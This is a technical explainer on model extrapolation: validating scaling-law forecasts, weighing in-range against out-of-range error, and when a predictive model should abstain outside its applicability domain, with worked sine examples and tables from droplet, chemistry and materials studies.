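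The two formulas differ mainly in their floors, and small runs are rarely enough to determine a floor. On the Farseer runs, the fitted floor was 0.45 with the Chinchilla formula and 0.03 with Skaling. Videau and colleagues don't take the 0.03 to mean that there is really no floor. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data could not distinguish a floor from a term that was still slowly falling.

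The effect of uncertainty about the exponent also grows with distance from the small runs, in proportion to the logarithm of that distance (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*). If the exponent is wrong by 0.02, the predicted loss above the floor is off by about 5% at ten times the compute and 15% at a thousand times.

These calculations assume that the curve keeps its shape. Caballero and colleagues studied a task in which a network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps and then improves. Their formula could predict past such a bend only if some of the fitted runs were close enough to it. A successful test at ten times the compute is no evidence about whether the curve bends at a hundred times the compute.

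Published tests mostly cover short extrapolations. The seven far runs in the Farseer set use only 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest run in the main set, and those for SK-Grid use about ten times. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) includes a longer extrapolation. It predicts the loss of the 175-billion-parameter language model OPT from smaller versions, using size constants borrowed from another family of models. The error grew quickly with distance, from 15% when the largest smaller version had 30 billion parameters to 25% with 13 billion and 37% with 8.7 billion, though borrowing the constants probably made these errors larger than a full fit would have.

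### What to hold out and what to report

As with other extrapolation splits, the held-out runs should be about as far beyond the fitted runs as the planned run is beyond the largest small run. If the small runs use between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOPs and the planned run will use 10²², the analyst can fit each formula to runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs and choose the one that best predicts the runs near 10²¹. If the planned run will also have an unusual number of tokens per parameter, the held-out runs should include some with that ratio.

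The same test is impossible for a planned run of 10²⁴ FLOPs, because holding out a factor of 1,000 would leave only the smallest runs for fitting. The developer can instead train a few intermediate models and compare each with its forecast before going further. The Delphi project, an open set of language models, did this with seven runs at up to about 300 times the compute of the runs used for fitting. The developer can check again during the planned run, since Choshen and colleagues found that a model's final loss usually becomes predictable from its own training about a third of the way through.

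Noise limits how finely formulas can be ranked. Choshen and colleagues, who fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to published models, report that changing only the random seed can change the loss by up to about 4%, and that the lowest prediction error was typically also 4%. The errors in Videau and colleagues' carefully controlled runs were much smaller, so developers should measure the noise for each project by repeating some runs with new seeds. If two formulas' errors on a few held-out runs differ by less than that noise, the developer should keep both forecasts.

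A forecast also needs an interval based on past extrapolation errors. Bryant and Liu sort the runs by compute, fit the formula to the lowest 40% and record its errors on the rest. They repeat this, moving the cut up by 5 percentage points at a time, until it passes 85%. The middle 90% of these errors gives the interval. For example, if those errors range from −0.02 to +0.05 in log loss and the formula predicts a loss of 2.00, the interval is 2.00e^−0.05 to 2.00e^0.02, or 1.90 to 2.04. Unlike the spread between refits, this interval includes errors from a wrong formula, but only at the extrapolation distances the small runs allow.

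The report to whoever approves the run should give the forecast, interval and prediction envelope from every formula that did well on the held-out runs. It should also state how many runs were held out and how far beyond the fitted runs they were. Forecasts are easier to judge as compute than as loss. A manager may see little difference between predicted losses of 1.93 and 1.98, but will want to know that one formula predicts it will take almost four times as much compute as the other does to reach the same loss.

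## When should in-range error still decide, and when should a model decline to answer?

Unlike scaling laws, most models mainly receive inputs like those in the training data, with an occasional one from further out. If p is the share of out-of-range inputs in deployment, a model's deployment risk is

R = (1 − p) × R_in + p × R_out,

where R_in and R_out are its average losses inside and outside the training range.

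In the earlier sine example, x − x³/6 has a mean squared error of 0.0000061 in range (0 to 1) and 0.393 outside it (1 to 3). For 0.98 sin x, the errors are 0.000109 and 0.00026. Let g be the first candidate's advantage in range and h its disadvantage outside. The two risks are equal when

p = g/(g + h) = 0.000103/(0.000103 + 0.393) ≈ 0.026%.

So 0.98 sin x is the better choice once more than about one input in 3,800 is out of range.

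### When in-range error should decide

The break-even share is often much higher than this. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (Zhang, 2026) compares models that predict the size of droplets formed in a channel about a fifth of a millimetre wide. It reports each model's average percentage error on random splits, and again with each of six fluid chemistries left out in turn. The last column shows the error, calculated from these results, when 20% of the inputs have a new chemistry.

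| Model | Random split | New chemistry | 20% new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 3.65 | 16.60 | 6.24 |
| XGBoost | 3.91 | 10.24 | 5.18 |
| Random forest | 5.32 | 9.07 | 6.07 |

On these figures, the Gaussian process is the best choice if new chemistries make up less than about 4% of the inputs. XGBoost is best between 4% and 55%, even though it doesn't have the lowest error in either test, and the random forest is best above that. A laboratory that rarely changes its chemistry should therefore choose by in-range error. The thresholds are rough, because the new-chemistry errors are averages over only six groups and the in-range errors of the Gaussian process and XGBoost are nearly equal.

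In-range error should decide here because new inputs are rare, even though it doesn't predict which model will handle them best. On three further datasets, Zhang ranked six models by random-split error and by error on new fluids, devices, lipids or source papers. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from −0.77 to 0.37 over the six tests.

### How many new inputs, and how far out?

The break-even share also depends on where the new inputs lie. This table repeats the sine calculation with the out-of-range inputs spread evenly from 1 to different limits.

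| Furthest input | Share above which 0.98 sin x is better |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | none |
| 1.5 | 14% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.026% |

If no input exceeds 1.2, x − x³/6 has the lower risk whatever share p of the inputs is out of range. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 3 lowers the threshold for p by a factor of more than 500, so an analyst who knows p exactly but not how far out of range the inputs go can still choose the wrong model.

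An analyst who is unsure about p can use its expected value, because the risk is linear in p. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no inputs will be out of range and a 10% chance that 1% of them will be. The expected share is 0.1%, above 0.026%, so 0.98 sin x has the lower expected risk even though out-of-range inputs will probably never occur. This shortcut fails if inputs tend to fall further out of range when more of them are out of range, as in an exceptional heatwave.

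Estimating p, the share of deployment inputs that are out of range, doesn't require labels. By the same 3/n calculation as for failure rates, showing that p is below 0.026% would take a random sample of about 11,400 inputs, none of them out of range. The sample also has to represent future use, and a year of records from one factory is little help in predicting its inputs after it installs a new machine.

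### Declining outside a declared range

The analyst can use different models for different inputs. In the sine example, using x − x³/6 for x up to 1 and 0.98 sin x above 1 has a lower risk than using either alone. If no candidate is reliable outside the range, the system can decline to answer and pass the case to a slower calculation, a new measurement or a person.

If a model declines every out-of-range input, with a loss of c each time, its risk becomes (1 − p) × R_in + p × c. When p = 1%, x − x³/6 with refusals has lower risk than 0.98 sin x without them as long as c is below 0.010, the loss from an error of about 0.1. We can then choose by in-range error again, because no candidate has to answer outside the range.

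Declining to answer depends on recognizing out-of-range inputs. Even if refusals carried no penalty, a check that missed more than about 2.7% of typical out-of-range inputs would make 0.98 sin x the better choice at p = 1%. The check is a simple comparison when there is one input variable, but it is much harder when there are many.

Chemists call the region in which they trust a model its applicability domain. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for working with molecules, includes 11 ways to define one. Some use the range of each feature or the convex hull, and others use the distance to the nearest training molecules. Another uses leverage, the quantity behind XAIC's penalty. Leverage measures how strongly a linear regression's prediction at a new input depends on small changes in the training outcomes. For a straight line fitted to many inputs spread evenly over [0, 1], the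 leverage at x = 2 is 14 times the training average. A common rule flags inputs with leverage above three times the average, so it would flag this one.

Error tends to rise with distance from the training data. *QT-Net* (2026), a study of models that predict properties of atoms in molecules, found this in every model configuration it tested. In *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026), both the predictions and their error bars became less reliable where the training data were sparse. The researchers gave materials in those sparse regions low priority for compute-intensive follow-up calculations.

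But a trend across many cases is weak evidence about any single one. *ToxLens* (2026) sorted test molecules into quarters by their similarity to the training set and measured how well a model detected toxicity in each. The average AUC was 0.77 in the least similar quarter and 0.86 in the most similar. For some kinds of toxicity, though, the AUC did not rise steadily with similarity, and for one widely used test it barely changed. Declining to predict for the least similar quarter would have discarded many correct predictions.

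Declining to answer does the most harm when the goal is to find something new. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) used a model to screen 18,992 computer-generated molecules for smell. It warns that keeping only molecules inside the model's applicability domain tends to select the least novel ones. Even so, about a quarter of the candidates were both inside the domain and unlike the molecules in two large reference collections. The paper also notes that a prediction with a high probability may still be unreliable, so the domain check has to be separate from the model's confidence.

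### When the failures look familiar

The microfluidics study, from October 2026, is a demanding test of such checks. Zhang trained XGBoost on 868 droplet measurements and tested it on 64 measurements from four other sources. The average error was 5.3% on random splits and 11.0% on the external measurements.

The study also gave each prediction a conformal interval. This method widens a model's predicted range by a margin calculated from held-out data, so that 90% of new cases from the same distribution should fall inside. The intervals covered 91.0% of internal test cases but only 55.1% of external ones. In a later version of the analysis, calibrating on device geometries absent from training raised external coverage from 52.1% to 84.8%, but the average interval grew from 34 to 90 micrometres, which is wider than many of the droplets.

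A distance check kept the 26 of 64 external cases closest to the training data. The model's error was at most 10 micrometres on 24 of those 26 (92%), compared with 59% of all 64. But the check kept every case from two sources and none from the other two, so it identified which sources resembled the training data, not which individual predictions were reliable. It also rejected 14 of the 38 predictions that were accurate to within 10 micrometres.

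Zhang then compared several scores more strictly, using each to rank the 64 cases from most to least trustworthy and averaging the relative error of the retained cases over every possible cut-off. A useful score should have a low average.

| Score | Average error of retained cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Channel size alone | 7.3 |
| Learned boundary around the training data | 8.8 |
| Distance from the centre of the data, adjusted for correlations | 9.5 |
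| Distance to the five nearest training points | 10.5 |
| Random order | 10.9 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 12.7 |

Channel size beat every applicability check, even though it does not measure unfamiliarity. Ensemble disagreement caught most of the large errors in the earlier astrochemistry surrogates but did worse than a random order here, so it needs testing on each new task.

In another test, Zhang held out all 87 measurements made with one surfactant, a soap-like additive, and fixed the model and success criteria before looking at the results. Every input was within its training range, so a minimum-and-maximum check accepted all 87. The error was 19.8%, above the 11.4% limit, and the 90% intervals covered only 44.8% of the cases. The likely cause is that the recorded inputs left out properties of the surfactant that affect droplet size, so the relation between inputs and outcome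 changed. A check on those inputs alone cannot detect such a change.

A second sealed test, on tiny fat capsules made in another laboratory, combined both problems. Only 18 of the 57 cases fell within the training range for every input, so the checks did give a warning. But the median error was 88% even among those 18.

Input checks worked better when the change was obvious. When the model trained on one type of droplet device and predicted for another, the nearest-neighbour check rejected every case. This was right, since the average error was 22% in one direction and 69% in the other. Importance weighting in effect rejected cases too. Its weighted intervals were infinitely wide for every case from another device type or external source, so they had 100% coverage but gave no information.

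When a model declines a case, measuring that case can also provide a label for adapting the model. In an analysis done after the surfactant results were known, Zhang adapted the model using two of the new measurements, and the median error on the rest fell from 19.9% to 8.9%. With 20 measurements, it was 4.2%. The same method did not reliably help with data from the other laboratory. Across 106 groups of data, the model's errors on two labelled cases predicted how much adaptation would help, with a rank correlation of 0.80, compared with −0.07 for a measure of distance from the training data.

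### Bounds from slopes seen in the data

Theoretical guarantees outside the range also depend on an assumption about the true function. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that the function is no more extreme outside the data than inside. In the simplest case, its slope in every direction stays between the lowest and highest slopes seen in the data. With one input, suppose the data end at b and the slopes range from m to M. Then for any x beyond b,

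f(b) + m(x − b) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b) + M(x − b).

The midpoint of the bounds is the prediction with the smallest worst-case squared error. In simulations where the assumption held, Pfister and Bühlmann found that several regression methods extrapolated differently, but the differences disappeared when they replaced the methods' predictions with these midpoints, so the choice of model mattered much less.

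A model can also use the width of the bounds to determine when to decline. Pfister and Bühlmann divide this width by the standard deviation of the noise, so a score above 1 means that the uncertainty from extrapolation is larger than the noise. Unlike a plain distance, this score does not depend on inputs that have no effect on the outcome. In the simulations, ordering cases by distance kept the error low for about 50% of them, while ordering by the score kept it low for about 75%.

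Pfister and Bühlmann also tested prediction intervals on real tree and shellfish data, leaving out one range of tree or shell sizes at a time. Standard 80% intervals covered too few cases in some of these tests. The adjusted intervals avoided this but were somewhat too wide. These results support the assumption for those two datasets, but Pfister and Bühlmann acknowledge that nobody can check it where there are no data.

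In the sine example, the assumption is false. On [0, 1], the slope of sin x lies between 0.54 and 1, so the bounds at x = 2 are 1.38 and 1.84. The true value is 0.91, outside this narrow interval, because the curve flattens and turns downward. Nothing in the training data would reveal this mistake. If the data had extended to x = π, they would have covered every slope that sine has, from −1 to 1, and the bounds would have held everywhere.

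### Regular behaviour in the tails

Extreme-value methods, which can also estimate rare test errors, assume that relationships become simpler among very large values. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* describes a regression method that rescales the input and outcome to the same standard distribution. On that scale, the median outcome often follows a nearly straight line when the input is large. The analyst can fit this line to the largest training inputs and extend it beyond them, with a guarantee on the relative error up to a distance that depends on the amount of data.

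For classification, a similar assumption is that far from the centre, only the proportions of the inputs matter, not their overall size. The analyst trains on the most extreme examples, using only their proportions as inputs. Cross-validation can choose between such classifiers, but its precision depends on the number of extreme examples. If 1% of 10,000 validation points are extreme, only 100 points are available for the comparison.

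These methods are for rare inputs from the same source as the training data, not for a new hospital or device. The assumption also fails if the relationship between inputs and output changes beyond the largest values on record. Suppose an analyst fits a line that predicts a river's height from rainfall, using records from before the river ever overflowed its banks. Once it overflows, the water spreads out and the height rises more slowly, so the line predicts too great a height. A classifier that uses only the proportions between its inputs would miss a machine fault that occurs above 900 °C at any pressure.

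### When more in-range data helps outside the range

*Into the danger zone*, from September 2026, proves that for some functions the out-of-range error also falls toward zero as training data grow. The functions must be holomorphic, meaning they remain differentiable when their inputs are complex numbers. How far the result extends depends on where the functions stop being holomorphic.

Polynomials fitted to training data on [−1, 1] can extrapolate the function 1/(1 + x²) only to about x = 1.41, even with unlimited noise-free data. This limit exists because the function's denominator is zero at the imaginary number i, although the function is smooth at every real number. For 1/(1 + 25x²), which also looks smooth, the limit is about 1.02. Sine has no such limit because it is finite at every complex number.

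Noise makes extrapolation much harder. A polynomial of degree 10 can stay between −1 and 1 across the training range and still reach 262,087 at x = 2, so an in-range error of 0.001 can grow to 262 there. Lower degrees reduce this risk, but the error then falls much more slowly as data are added. For suitable functions of very many inputs, in-range error already falls at this slower kind of rate. *Into the danger zone* shows that out-of-range error can fall at the same rate within a moderately larger region, provided most inputs have little effect.

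In its experiments on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on a fluid-flow problem, out-of-range error fell with more data, though more slowly than in-range error. *QT-Net* also found that the gap widened with more data. Its models' error on molecules with three or more rare atoms was 1.3 to 1.4 times their error on molecules with none after training on 160 molecules, and 1.8 to 1.9 times after training on the full set.

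The guarantee doesn't cover networks trained in the usual way, because the networks in the proof have specially constructed weights. The proof's polynomial method is also generally impractical to compute. If the true function has a kink or a jump just outside the data, as when a metal melts, the assumption is false. More data from inside the range then brings the model closer to the wrong continuation.

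The proof also uses a ratio that helps show when in-range error can decide. For any two models in a class, the ratio is their largest difference outside the range divided by their root mean square difference inside it. The largest such ratio in the class limits how far apart two models can be outside the range when they nearly agree within it. This maximum is about 8.7 for straight lines trained on [0, 1] and used up to 3, and at least 190 for a class that contains both x − x³/6 and 0.98 sin x. When the maximum is small, choosing between candidates that are nearly tied in range can't add much error outside the range. But this is useful only if some model in the class fits the true function in both regions, and no straight line does that for sine on [0, 3].
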